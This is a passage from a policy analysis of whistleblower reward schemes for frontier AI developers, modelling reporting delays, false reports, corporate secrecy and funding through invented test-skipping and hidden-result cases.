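Other AI harms could come all at once. Suppose a developer has skipped a required test and owes a $1 million penalty, and an insider would receive 30% of it, or $300,000, for reporting the violation. The untested model also has a 5% chance of causing a disaster within a year, which would raise the penalty to $50 million and her reward to $15 million. If she were sure to collect the larger reward after a disaster, the 5% chance of receiving it would have an expected value of $750,000, far more than the $300,000 she could get by reporting now.

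In practice, she would probably be too late. After a disaster, investigators would question everyone involved, and her colleagues would have strong reasons to talk. If she had only a one in twenty chance of being the first to report, the prospect of a larger reward would be worth $37,500. That is less than the $75,000 she would lose by waiting a year, at the 5% and 20% rates used above.

The number of people who know also matters. Suppose forty people know about a skipped test, and each of the insider's 39 colleagues reports at a rate of 5% a year. The combined rate is 195% a year, so she has only a 14% chance of still having her claim after twelve months. She should report immediately, even if the reward is growing at 40% a year. But if stigma reduces each colleague's rate to 0.5%, the combined rate falls to just under 20% and waiting pays again. This is why Depoorter and De Mot doubt that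 a race between whistleblowers can fully solve the problem. There may be almost no race if only two people have seen a result.

AI employees may also have a financial reason to wait that is unrelated to the reward. An engineer granted $1.1 million of shares vesting over four years, whose price has since tripled, receives $825,000 for each year she stays. If she expects to lose her job for reporting, she might wait for the next batch to vest. Cutting her reward for the delay would not reduce that temptation unless the cut was larger than the value of the shares. A law that let whistleblowers' shares keep vesting after retaliation would address this more directly.

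### Ways to remove the motive

The table compares five rules for the steady Medicare fraud described above. Each figure shows how much a plan to report after a given delay is worth on the day the fraud begins. It allows for 5% interest and a 20% annual risk of losing the claim, with all rates compounding continuously.

| Rule | Report after 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
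|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of treble damages | $1.7 million | $5.6 million | $8.7 million | $10.6 million |
| The same, with a $15 million cap | $1.7 million | $5.6 million | $8.7 million | $5.5 million |
| The same, uncapped, but shrinking by 15% a year | $1.6 million | $4.8 million | $6.5 million | $5.8 million |
| Fixed $5 million | $4.7 million | $3.9 million | $3.0 million | $1.8 million |
| 20% of treble damages from the first three months only | $1.7 million | $1.4 million | $1.1 million | $0.7 million |

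Carson and colleagues recommend a cap because it would reduce the temptation to delay reporting. Hutt and Dolinsky proposed a $15 million cap to save money. It would also shorten the most profitable wait from four years to 25 months, when the reward reaches the cap. But it would not shorten the wait for a fraud a tenth of the size, because the reward would be only $2.9 million after four years.

Shrinking the reward by 15% a year works less well than the original example suggested. This cancels out 40% growth, but the reward for reporting a steady fraud grows much faster than that at first, so the most profitable wait falls only to two and a half years. To cut it to six months, the government would have to halve the whistleblower's share roughly every five months.

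A steep reduction would also hurt people who delayed out of fear. Suppose an engineer needs $8 million to break even, and the government offers $10 million for a prompt report. If she is too frightened to come forward for three years, the 15% annual reduction leaves her with about $6.4 million, and she may never report. Fear seems to be a much more common cause of delay than strategy, so a steep reduction could easily prevent more reports than it speeds up.

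A gentler rule excludes harm that happens after the insider learns of the violation, so her reward stops growing but she keeps what she has already earned. In the version in the table's last row, she has three months to gather evidence and try internal channels before the exclusion begins. Proving when she knew is difficult, because an AI developer's records might show who opened a test result and when, but perhaps not who understood it. The rule also doesn't help with dangers that haven't yet caused harm, because a reward based on a share of past damage would be zero.

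A fixed sum always makes waiting unprofitable. Severity bands are nearly as good, but they can give people a reason to wait until a danger moves into a higher band. Suppose the engineer would earn $1 million for reporting a model now and might earn $5 million after the model is trained further. At the same 5% and 20% rates, waiting a year costs her about $250,000, so she gains by waiting if the chance of reaching the higher band is above roughly 6%. The agency could remove this motive by paying her $1 million now and another $4 million if the model later turns out to belong in the higher band.

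### The federal fraud programme of October 2026

A government can also try to speed up reporting by paying part of the reward early. The Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which the Justice Department (2026) announced on 20 October, pays much sooner than other American programmes. Edward Baker (2026) points out in *The Joker's Wild* that those programmes make whistleblowers wait until the legal process has finished, which often takes years.

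News reports conflict on what it pays. President Trump told reporters that whistleblowers would receive 1% of the fraud they reported, with no limit, and that he would decide who deserved the money (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will compensate fraud whistleblowers*, 2026). The White House described a maximum of $30,000 for tips that lead to a conviction or a significant enforcement action, according to Superville.

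The department's written rules differ from both accounts. According to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Fraud-Tip Reward Claims Clash With Justice Department Rules* (2026), the rules offer $10,000 to $30,000 for each qualifying tip that leads to criminal charges, even without a conviction, and contain no 1% formula. The department decides whether to pay, and normally does so once the charges become public. The programme will run for an initial three years, and the department has not specified how much of its $25 million is for rewards.

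Unless the department changes its written rules, they are a better guide than the president's remarks. At 1%, a tip about a $3 million fraud would earn $30,000, the same as the written maximum. A tip about a $100 billion fraud, the example Trump discussed, would earn $1 billion, which is 40 times the programme's budget. Unlike the fixed payment, a 1% reward would also grow with the fraud, giving people a reason to wait before reporting.

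The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) describes an early payment, whose recipients can still qualify for a larger reward if the case ends in a big penalty or forfeiture. The department hopes that more certainty about the amount and timing will encourage people to report promptly. People who took an active part in the fraud cannot collect.

This fixed payment could help someone who is short of money or doubts that the government will ever pay. But it would barely affect an insider who is waiting for a much larger reward to grow. In the original example, the $1 million reward grows at 40% a year, and she gains about $150,000 a year by waiting. Adding a fixed $30,000 payment raises her annual cost of waiting by only 25% of $30,000, or $7,500. The fixed payment would have to be $600,000 to cancel out her gain.

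An AI programme that combined a fixed payment with a growing share would therefore need to make the fixed part large. It would also need a trigger other than criminal charges, such as the agency's staff confirming the danger, which might take a few weeks of testing.

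## Do large rewards bring false reports or make companies hide information?

Larger rewards could attract more false reports. An agency that confirms a danger before paying will rarely reward a false report, but it still has to investigate it. Larger rewards could also make companies hide more from their employees, because employees can report only what they know.

### When lying pays

*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017; final journal version 2021) analyses this with a model of one firm and one employee. The firm decides whether to break the law. The employee sees what it did and decides whether to accuse it, truthfully or not. If a court then convicts the firm, the employee receives a reward, *R*. If the court acquits the firm, the employee receives a punishment for lying, *f*, which Givati's model does not include. The key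 assumption is that the court is right more often than wrong about both guilty and innocent firms.

The employee makes an accusation if

*chance of winning* / *chance of losing* > *f* / *R*

For example, suppose that the court convicts 80% of guilty developers and 10% of innocent ones. The odds of winning are 4 to 1 for a true accusation and 1 to 9 for a false one. If the reward is $8 million, the employee will accuse only guilty developers as long as the punishment for a failed accusation is equivalent to losing between $0.9 million and $32 million. With a milder punishment, she would accuse innocent developers too. She would accuse no one if the punishment were harsher, so developers could break the law without being accused.

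Suppose retaliation costs the employee $2 million whether or not she tells the truth. Buccirossi and colleagues show that the reward won't encourage false reports if it exceeds the punishment by twice that loss, so a $4 million punishment would call for an $8 million reward. Someone with an even chance of winning would then break even. An honest employee has better odds than that and a liar has worse, so only the honest one reports. In the example, the honest employee gains $3.6 million on average and the liar loses $4.8 million.

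A second court would have to decide whether the employee lied, because losing a case does not prove it. If that court convicted 60% of liars, the $4 million punishment would have to rise to about $6.7 million to keep the same guarantee. Few engineers could pay that much. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that programmes with large rewards need criminal penalties for lying and are a bad idea in countries with unreliable courts.

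Judges may also distrust witnesses who stand to gain millions and demand more evidence from them. This protects innocent firms but lets more guilty ones escape. If the stricter standard cut the conviction rate for guilty developers from 80% to 50%, the honest employee's expected gain would fall from $3.6 million to nothing, and she would keep quiet. Making the court more accurate is the only change in the model that helps without this kind of drawback.

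The $2 million loss also discourages false reports. Even with no punishment, a 10% chance of $8 million is worth $800,000, which is less than a well-paid engineer with a good career ahead of her would lose by inventing a violation. Someone the company is about to dismiss has much less to lose. Those running an AI programme should therefore worry more about false reports from people who are leaving, although some of them will be leaving because they raised a real problem.

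Punishing lies does not prevent honest mistakes. Buccirossi and colleagues quote the legal scholar Amanda Rose, who thinks fabrication is unlikely under the SEC's programme, partly because people submit tips under penalty of perjury. She worries instead that a large reward could lead people "to view honest conduct as suspicious". Such misplaced suspicion seems the greater risk in AI, where an engineer might read an ambiguous test result as evidence of a cover-up.

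### False reports in American programmes

Few people seem to have lied to collect American rewards. A FREE policy brief mentions very few anecdotal cases of malicious or false reporting. According to VoxEU, US agencies argue that well-run programmes increase detection and largely cover their own administrative costs.

The agencies have an interest in saying so, and lies are hard to count. About 64% of the health-care qui tam suits that Leder-Luis studied recovered nothing, but nobody knows how many of the whistleblowers who filed them were lying, mistaken, or right but unable to prove it. The best evidence is indirect. If larger rewards had brought many invented claims, suits should have become less likely to settle, but Dey and colleagues found no such fall when rewards grew.

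Rewards also seem to bring in true reports. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied fraud at large American companies and found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in industries where the False Claims Act offers rewards, such as health care, compared with 14% elsewhere. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. British financial regulators argued against rewards in 2014, saying there was no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures. Buccirossi and colleagues object that the regulators ignored published research, including the study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales.

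### The cost of sorting reports

Even honest reports can waste an agency's time. If an AI agency received 15,000 tips a year, about as many as the SEC gets excluding those from its two most prolific tipsters, and spent two hours on each, it would need about 18 full-time staff just to read them.

Language models have made this problem much worse for bug bounties. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 because they were receiving too many worthless AI-written reports. According to LWN, project leader Daniel Stenberg had earlier added a form that asked people whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He had also banned people who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough.

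Google had the same problem despite having far more staff. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that Google warned in March 2026 of a surge in AI-generated reports, some of which described bugs that did not exist. By early October, Google had temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty programme. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes the decision to invalid reports that overwhelmed reviewers. Google can't ignore all AI-written reports, because AI also finds many real bugs.

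Large rewards would make such reports more tempting. A report that costs $1 to generate is worth sending for a $7,500 bounty if its chance of success is better than one in 7,500, and for an $8 million reward if the chance is better than one in 8 million. The threat of punishment hardly helps, because it is hard to prove that someone who pasted in a chatbot's answer knew it was wrong, or even to identify them.

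Rewards for insiders are easier to protect from false reports. The agency could pay large rewards only to people who have worked for the developer or had access to its systems, and confirm this before anyone studies the report. A lawyer could confirm it for someone who wants to stay anonymous. This check would exclude nearly all the machine-written reports from strangers. Outsiders would need a different test, such as a demonstration that the agency's staff can run themselves.

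### Warning systems that managers distort

Companies may respond to rewards by changing what their employees find out. Several economists have modelled this response, but nobody has shown that rewards have caused it in practice.

Nan's *Whistleblowing and Information System Design* describes a model, developed with Qiu and Zheng, of a manager and an employee. The manager first commits to a system that gives early warnings of defects. The employee sees the warnings and can either find and fix the defect or blow the whistle. The key assumption is that the manager wants to maximise the firm's value and has no crime to hide. If whistleblowing is impossible, such a manager chooses a perfectly accurate system.

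With a large enough reward, the manager may choose a distorted system instead. The best system for the firm has a pessimistic bias if defects seem unlikely to begin with, and an optimistic bias if they seem likely. This is because some whistleblowing in the model has no merit. Such reports cause the firm to be shut down or sold off wastefully, and they give the employee less reason to work on a fix.

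A pessimistic bias in the warning system could help the manager by making employees less sure that a warning is real. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 5% of models have a dangerous defect. If the system is perfect, an employee who sees a warning knows that the defect is real and might go straight to the regulator. If the system still catches every defect but also raises false alarms about 20% of safe models, a warning means only a 21% chance of a defect, so she has more reason to investigate first. But if 60% of models are defective, a warning from the same system means an 88% chance of a defect, and the manager might prefer a system that misses some defects.

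In a related model by Nan and Zheng, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell an employee, who could fix it or report it. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* explains that moderate rewards work well, but if they are too large, the manager expects the employee to report the defect and so says nothing. The defect then goes unfixed, and whistleblowing becomes less common because employees have nothing to report. Zheng gives the example of Theranos, the blood-testing start-up whose founder tightly controlled what employees knew about its faulty devices. Theranos shows the harm that secrecy can do, but its founder had a fraud to hide, so it is not evidence that rewards cause secrecy.

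### Less misconduct but worse decisions

Banerjee, Hu and Kim (2024), in *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication*, show how a reward could reduce misconduct and still leave a company worse off. In their model, a manager decides how much of the firm's cash to invest in a project and how much to divert for private benefit. After a public disclosure about the project, the manager privately tells an employee how it is going, and can exaggerate, though doing so carries a personal penalty. The employee uses this report to make a decision that should fit the project's true state. She can also leak what the manager told her, and a larger reward makes her leak more precise. An investor then sets the share price.

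The key assumption is that the manager's pay depends on the share price. More precise leaks give investors a better idea of how the project is going, so the manager gains more by investing the cash and diverts less of it. But investors also rely more on the leaks, so the manager has more reason to exaggerate to the employee, because the exaggeration may reach investors. The employee then makes worse decisions because she has worse information.

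The firm's value keeps rising as the reward grows if her decisions matter little to the firm, but rises at first and then falls if they matter a lot. More precise public disclosures always help in the model, because they reduce both the diversion of cash and the exaggeration.

Banerjee and colleagues cite one 2010 study that fits their theory. It found that firms accused by whistleblowers were more likely to have unclear internal communication. But unclear communication could also have caused the problems that employees reported. Banerjee and colleagues accept that their theory is hard to test, partly because firms usually change how they communicate after a leak.

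Frontier developers are probably among the firms where employees' decisions matter a lot. A safety team has to choose safeguards that fit what an AI model can do. If managers understate the AI's capabilities to the team in case someone reports them, the team might choose safeguards that are too weak. The economic model covers only the value of the firm, so it leaves out the harm that weak safeguards could do to everyone else.

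### Whether employees stop reporting internally

Employees might also respond to a reward by going to the government instead of their managers. *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki, 2018) models an employee who learns that her corporation is committing a crime or is about to. She first decides whether to tell the compliance department, which can make the crime less profitable. The corporation then decides whether to go ahead. If it does, she decides whether to report it to a regulator for a reward. She dislikes the harm the crime would do, so she has a reason to prevent it even though she would lose the reward. The key assumption is that the compliance department is honest.

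A small reward does little, because the company doesn't expect an employee to go to the regulator and can ignore her internal report. A moderate reward makes the threat of going to the regulator credible, so internal reports work better and more employees make them. If the reward is very large, an employee would rather let the crime happen and collect the reward than report the problem internally.

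The table follows Iwasaki's numerical example, in which the crime would do 120 units of harm. I have calculated the figures from Iwasaki's equations.

| Expected reward | Chance of an internal report | Chance of an external report if the crime happens | Chance that the crime happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 14% | 38% | 78% |
| 10 | 21% | 77% | 53% |
| 13 | 18% | 100% | 41% |
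| 18.5 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Internal reporting peaks at a reward of about 10, but the best reward for society is 13. Raising the reward from 10 to 13 slightly reduces internal reporting but deters more crime through the threat of external reports. Beyond 13, everyone who sees the crime happen already reports it, so a larger reward only discourages people from preventing it.

The available data do not suggest that rewards have caused internal reporting to collapse. In a survey by the Institute of Internal Auditors, 84% of respondents had seen no change in tips to their company hotlines since the SEC's programme began in August 2011, according to Treasury & Risk (2012). But the programme was little more than a year old, and many employees may not have heard of it.

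Most people who collect rewards have also tried to report internally. Iwasaki cites a survey in which 96 of 107 employees who filed qui tam suits between 2007 and 2010 had done so. In the SEC's programme, about 83% of the current and former employees who received rewards had reported internally or understood that their supervisors or compliance staff already knew. These figures do not show what would have happened without rewards. They also leave out anyone whose internal report solved the problem, and anyone who stayed silent while gathering evidence and never received a reward.

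Dey and colleagues found, more usefully, that larger rewards did not make relators less likely to complain internally. But they studied people who eventually sued over fraud, and their finding cannot show whether managers had started to tell employees less.

A fall in internal reporting could harm companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, by Stubben and Welch, examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. According to JD Supra, companies with well-used systems faced fewer lawsuits, paid less to settle them and had fewer employees report to outside agencies. The systems may not fully explain these differences, because well-run companies may be better at both encouraging reports and avoiding lawsuits.

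### What secrecy would cost an AI company

Discussing test results openly within an AI company helps make models safer. If a researcher posts an odd result where 400 colleagues can see it, one of them might recognise it from another model or notice that the test was broken. Those colleagues can't help if the researcher shows the result only to a manager.

Secrecy can also cancel out the effect of a larger reward. In the earlier example, forty people know about a skipped test, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. Suppose a larger reward raises each person's chance to 20%, but the developer responds by letting only four people know. The chance of at least one report falls from 87% to 59%, and 36 people who might have objected to skipping the test never hear about it.

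It would be hard to tell whether a reward had caused a company to hide information, because frontier developers already have good reasons to restrict it, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping dangerous results from spreading. They also face lawsuits in which their internal messages could become evidence. A reward would strengthen their motive to hide information, but nobody knows by how much.

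### Mandatory records

A law could limit the damage by requiring developers to run certain tests, keep the raw results and record who saw them. A manager who avoided a required test so that nobody could report the result would then break the law. Records would also help investigators dismiss false reports. If an engineer claimed that a developer had skipped a test, investigators could check the logs in an afternoon instead of weighing her word against her manager's. This kind of improvement in accuracy always helps in the model by Buccirossi and colleagues.

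But a developer could comply with such a law by running a weak test and keeping complete records of it. So the law would also need to cover the quality of the tests, and the regulator would need staff who could judge it. A developer could also move sensitive discussions from written messages to meetings.

### Rewards for reporting internally first

Requiring people to report internally before they can claim a reward would keep managers informed, but it is risky when the managers are responsible for the violation. Buccirossi and colleagues extend their model to this case and find that the company can use the internal report to arrange a cover-up. Suppose the penalty is $20 million, the court convicts 80% of guilty developers, and there is no retaliation. A guilty developer would pay up to $16 million, its expected penalty, to stop a report. With an $8 million reward and a $4 million punishment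 for losing the case, the employee expects to gain $5.6 million by going to the government. Once an internal report has identified the employee, the developer can offer a payment between those amounts, perhaps as a promotion, that leaves both better off.

Buccirossi and colleagues therefore oppose the requirement, and even warn against making internal reporting easier. Iwasaki's model is more favourable to internal reporting because it assumes an honest compliance department. Which view fits AI better depends on the danger being reported. Managers would probably welcome a report that someone had accidentally left a monitor off, but not one about a test they had decided to skip.

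People who report internally may also face more retaliation. Kohn, Petit and colleagues found in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections* that over 90% of retaliation cases under two federal laws over eight years involved people who had reported internally. This is weak evidence if about 90% of whistleblowers report internally at some point, because they would then account for about 90% of retaliation cases even if internal reporting were no more dangerous.

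A better rule would let the employee choose where to report, without losing the reward if she reports internally. In Iwasaki's model, large rewards discourage internal reports only because someone who prevents the crime loses the reward. A government could pay her if she filed a dated copy of her internal report with the regulator and the developer then fixed a serious problem. The regulator would have to confirm that the problem was real and that nobody had staged it.

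### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could reduce the harm from secrecy if the law guaranteed them access to models and test records. A developer could still decide which of its employees see a result, but it could not lawfully keep the result from the evaluators. The evaluators could also run their own tests, so a manager would gain less by choosing a distorted warning system.

Outside evaluators are an imperfect substitute for informed employees. An evaluator who arrives for a month before each release won't overhear a manager telling a team to stop looking for a problem. Evaluators may also become less careful if the government encourages whistleblowing, as auditors do in *Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing*. A regulator could counter this by checking some of the evaluators' work at random, including at developers where no employee has complained.

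## What would each rule pay in the same three cases?

The three cases below and all their figures are invented. In each, one insider makes a true report and the state collects the whole penalty. Depending on the rule, the reward is 30% of the penalty, 10% of the harm averted, or 10% of the information value.

### Three invented cases

In the hidden result case, a test shows that a developer's new model gives expert help with making a pathogen. Managers leave this out of the risk summary the law requires them to publish, and an engineer reports them within a week. Nobody has been hurt. The state imposes a $1 million penalty, which is California's maximum for first and repeat violations alike, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In this example, the regulator can also order safeguards. It thinks the model had a 5% chance of causing a $2 billion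 loss. The safeguards cut that chance to 1% and cost $30 million, mostly by delaying the release. The report therefore averts $80 million of expected harm, and subtracting the cost of the safeguards gives an information value of $50 million.

In the skipped test case, a developer releases a model without running a test it had promised in its safety framework. An engineer reports this, the regulator makes the developer run the test, and the test finds nothing. The state imposes a penalty of only $200,000 because the violation was not severe.

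In the late report case, an insider learns at the end of month one that a developer's AI agent has a flaw that lets criminals steal from its users. Users lose $50 million a month from then on. She reports the flaw at the start of month twelve, when losses have reached $500 million, and the company later pays a $50 million penalty. User complaints would have exposed the flaw a month later, so her report averts $50 million of losses. Withdrawing the agent at once costs $20 million more than the repair the company would have made after the complaints, so the information value is $30 million.

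| | 30% of the penalty | 10% of harm averted | 10% of information value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden result | $300,000 | $8 million | $5 million |
| Skipped test | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Late report | $15 million | $5 million | $3 million |

A reward set as a share of the penalty is 50 times as large for the late report as for the hidden result. If the insider had reported the flaw as soon as she learned of it, before anyone lost money, the penalty might have been $1 million and her reward $300,000. She earns $14.7 million more by waiting, and users lose $500 million in the meantime.

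Existing programmes soften this only a little. The SEC may consider potential harm when it sets a reward, according to *§ 240.21F-6 Criteria for determining amount of award* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. But this can only move the reward share between 10 and 30%. For the hidden result, moving from the lowest share to the highest would add at most $200,000, and the SEC would pay nothing anyway because the penalty does not exceed $1 million. Ontario's securities regulator pays 5 to 15% and caps rewards at C$5 million, according to *The Inside Track* (Lockhart, 2024), a study of rewards for reporting economic crime. The same terms in US dollars would cut the reward for the late report to $5 million, but pay at most $150,000 for the hidden result.

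The other two rules pay most for the hidden result, the early and important report. They also give the insider in the late report case a strong reason to hurry. Reporting at the end of month one would have averted $550 million of losses, and 10% of that is $55 million.

Both rules depend on guesses. Suppose the regulator had put the chance of a disaster at 0.5% instead of 5%, and thought the safeguards would cut it to 0.1%. The safeguards would then have cost $30 million and averted only $8 million of expected harm, so the regulator would sensibly not have ordered them, and the engineer would have received nothing. The reward for the late report depends on a guess about how long the flaw would otherwise have stayed hidden. If complaints would have taken six months to expose it instead of one, the reward for harm averted would be $30 million instead of $5 million.

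The zero rewards for the skipped test also depend on when the agency calculates them. Suppose that before the test there was a 2% chance of finding a danger like the one in the hidden result case, and that the test cost $500,000. At that point the report was worth $1.6 million in expected harm averted, which would earn a reward of $160,000, or $500,000 in information value, which would earn $50,000. An engineer who reports a skipped test cannot know what the test will find, so paying her nothing because the model turned out to be safe would discourage useful reports.

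Only the penalty rule avoids this guesswork, because officials just multiply two known numbers.

### A mixed schedule

A government could combine a fixed sum for verified, original information with a capped share of any penalty, and pay less to people who delay without a good reason:

*reward* = (*fixed sum* + *capped share of penalty*) × (1 − *deduction*)

Paying when no penalty follows has some precedent. Lockhart describes a South Korean programme that can pay up to about $391,000 for information that saved the government money, even without a successful prosecution. Senior officials who run North American reward programmes told Lockhart they would welcome a similar power, because some valuable information never leads to a recovery.

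The starting version uses the illustrative severity bands from earlier: $5 million for the hidden result, $100,000 for the skipped test and $1 million for the late report. It adds 30% of the penalty, up to $5 million. An insider who delays unreasonably loses 5% of the whole reward for each month after the first three. The late reporter waited ten months, so she loses 35%.

The table shows how the rewards change with the fixed sum, the cap and the deduction. The last column gives the reward in the late report case if the insider had instead reported the flaw at the end of month one and the penalty had been $1 million.

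| Schedule | Hidden result | Skipped test | Late report | Same flaw, reported at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | $5.3 million | $160,000 | $3.9 million | $1.3 million |
| Fixed sums doubled | $10.3 million | $260,000 | $4.6 million | $2.3 million |
| Fixed sums halved | $2.8 million | $110,000 | $3.6 million | $0.8 million |
| No cap | $5.3 million | $160,000 | $10.4 million | $1.3 million |
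| $1 million cap | $5.3 million | $160,000 | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
| No deduction | $5.3 million | $160,000 | $6.0 million | $1.3 million |
| 10% deduction a month | $5.3 million | $160,000 | $1.8 million | $1.3 million |
| $2 million cap and 10% deduction a month | $5.3 million | $160,000 | $0.9 million | $1.3 million |

The reward for the hidden result depends almost entirely on the fixed sum, because 30% of a $1 million penalty adds only $300,000. The cap and the deduction matter only for the late report.

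The starting version pays more for the hidden result than for the late report, but it still rewards waiting, because the late reporter receives three times what she would have received for reporting at once. At the 5% and 20% annual rates used earlier, interest and the risk that someone else reports first would reduce the value of waiting by about a fifth, which is far too little to offset the larger reward. Either lowering the cap to $1 million or combining a $2 million cap with a 10% monthly deduction would remove the motive to wait.

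A larger fixed sum also discourages waiting, because the insider has more to lose from the deduction. With the original cap and deduction, the fixed sum for this flaw would have to be about $8.4 million to make waiting unprofitable.

Low caps and steep deductions could also silence people who delayed out of fear. Under the last schedule in the table, a late reporter who expects to lose $2 million by reporting would receive only $0.9 million. To deal with this, the SEC considers under its rule whether the whistleblower had a legitimate reason for the delay, whether she took reasonable steps to stop the violation, and whether she came forward only after hearing of an investigation.

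The SEC has made such deductions in somewhat similar cases. In 2018 it "severely reduced" a reward to about $1.5 million, according to Orrick's *SEC awards whistleblower $1.5 million after reducing amount for reporting delay* (2018). The whistleblower shared some of the blame, had waited more than a year, and had reported only after learning of the SEC's investigation. In another case, the SEC said that "the award could have been higher had this whistleblower not hesitated", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC Reduces Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Award for Unreasonable Delay*. But the SEC cannot normally award less than 10% of the penalty, so the late report would still earn at least $5 million.

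Under the gentler rule, which ignores harm done after the insider learned of the flaw, she would receive $1.3 million before any deduction, whether she reported in month one or month twelve. But officials would have to estimate a penalty that nobody imposed.

A mixed schedule can also make the reward larger than the penalty, which Beri and Baker advise against because of the risk of staged violations. In the hidden result case, the engineer receives $5.3 million and the developer pays $1 million. But to share the $4.3 million difference, the two would have to build a truly dangerous model and accept a delay that costs $30 million. Harmless lapses are much easier to stage, because skipping a test costs nothing. In the skipped test case, the reward is $160,000 and the penalty is $200,000, so staging it would lose money. If the penalty were only $100,000, the reward would be $130,000 and staging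 it would make $30,000. The agency should therefore keep the total reward for a harmless lapse below the penalty.

### Safety staff

The engineer who ran the hidden test is the best witness to what it found, but the SEC's rules might exclude her. Under the eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit generally cannot claim a reward for what they learn in those jobs. Directors and senior officers generally cannot claim one for misconduct they hear about from someone else or through the company's own reporting system. If any of these people give the information to a friend, the SEC usually excludes the friend's report too.

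These exclusions make sense because a company already pays these people to find problems, and a large reward could tempt them to report a problem to the government before the company can fix it. But if an AI programme copied the rule, a developer could argue that testing models is a compliance job, since some laws require developers to follow their own testing frameworks. The programme would then exclude most of the people who know about dangerous results.

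The SEC makes three exceptions. Compliance staff can claim a reward if they reasonably believe that a report is needed to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. They can also claim once 120 days have passed since they told a supervisor or a senior legal or compliance officer.

None of these exceptions fits the hidden result well. A pathogen would mainly harm the public, the managers may not have obstructed any investigation, and the model could be on sale long before the 120 days are up. An AI programme would need an exception for danger to the public and a much shorter wait, perhaps two weeks, with no wait if a release is imminent.

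A fair rule would pay safety staff nothing extra for finding a fault, but would let them claim the full reward if the company hides the fault or releases the model without dealing with it. The tester in the hidden result case would get only her salary for discovering that the model could help with a pathogen, but she would qualify for the $5.3 million once her managers left the result out of the published summary.

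### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Outside auditors need a similar rule. The SEC generally excludes people at firms that a company hires for compliance work, internal audits or investigations from whistleblower awards. It also excludes accountants who discover a client's violation during an audit required by securities law. Without such a rule, an auditor could leave a serious fault out of the audit and then report it to the government for a reward.

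The SEC pays only for voluntary reports. A report does not count as voluntary if the authorities asked for the information first, or if the person had a legal duty to report it to the SEC or a contractual duty to report it to the authorities. Applied to AI, this rule would rightly exclude government evaluators working inside AI companies, whose job is to tell the government what they find. It would also exclude private auditors if the law required them to report serious faults to the regulator. The government could pay those auditors a fee that they lose if they miss something, as in the model by Bova and colleagues.

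Evaluators from independent organisations are harder to classify because developers often give them access to a model without paying them, which makes them neither employees nor contractors. Gitau and colleagues want the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to cover any person or organisation that a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. A reward programme could use the same definition, but an organisation that could collect $5 million for each dangerous model would have a reason to exaggerate borderline results. It would be safer to pay evaluators only for showing that a developer misreported their findings, rigged a test or misled a regulator.

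People with no inside access can qualify under the SEC's rules if their own analysis of public information reveals something new. Lockhart reports that most people rewarded by Ontario's programme did not work inside the company they reported. In AI, an outsider might notice that a developer's published test results contradict each other. A reward programme for AI could accept such reports if its staff could check them quickly.

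### People who took part

Denying rewards to everyone who took part in the wrongdoing would lose some of the best witnesses. Between 20 and 33% of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study were complicit. The share could easily be higher in AI, because dozens of people may help release a model after someone skipped a test.

The SEC can reduce the reward of someone who took part in the violation, depending on their role, seniority and intent, whether they profited, and how serious the violation was. Lockhart summarises this as a rule that "participants" may still receive something but "architects" may not. Reporting doesn't protect anyone from prosecution, and anyone convicted over the violation gets nothing. Under the False Claims Act, a court can similarly reduce the share of a relator who planned and initiated the fraud, and a relator convicted of a crime for their part in it gets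 nothing.

In the hidden result case, an engineer who wrote the misleading summary on her manager's orders might receive half of the $5.3 million. The manager who gave the order should receive nothing, because otherwise managers could create violations and collect rewards for reporting them.

### Paying when there is no fine

The penalty-based part of the reward can come out of the penalty itself, so only the fixed sum needs another source of money. If the government pays two rewards of $5 million, five of $1 million and twenty of $100,000 in a typical year, the total is $17 million before staff costs.

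The money could come from a fund of penalties from other cases, like the SEC's. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Program Rules*, that fund does not depend on yearly funding from Congress. That makes payment more certain, which matters to an engineer who may wait years for her reward.

A fund like this would work badly under the current state AI laws. The maximum penalty of $1 million would leave $700,000 after the whistleblower received 30%, so a single $5 million fixed sum would take more than seven such penalties. The fund would also run out of money if developers obeyed the law, even though their models could still have dangerous capabilities that break no law. By contrast, the $50 million penalty in the late reporter's case would leave enough for nine of the largest fixed sums after the reporter received $3.9 million.

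New York already has most of what it would need for a levy. The amended RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, will charge large frontier developers pro rata shares of the cost of administering the law. A developer may not operate a frontier model in the state unless it has paid. The law does not create any rewards for the charge to fund, but the legislature could add them. It would also need to restore protection from retaliation because, according to Cooley, the amendments removed a section of the original Act that specifically protected people who reported safety concerns at frontier developers.

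If ten large developers split the $17 million equally, each would pay $1.7 million a year. The law covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the levy would be less than 0.34% of any developer's revenue. Careful developers would help pay for reports about careless ones, which is somewhat unfair. But charging each developer for the reports made about it would give managers another reason to hide problems from their staff.

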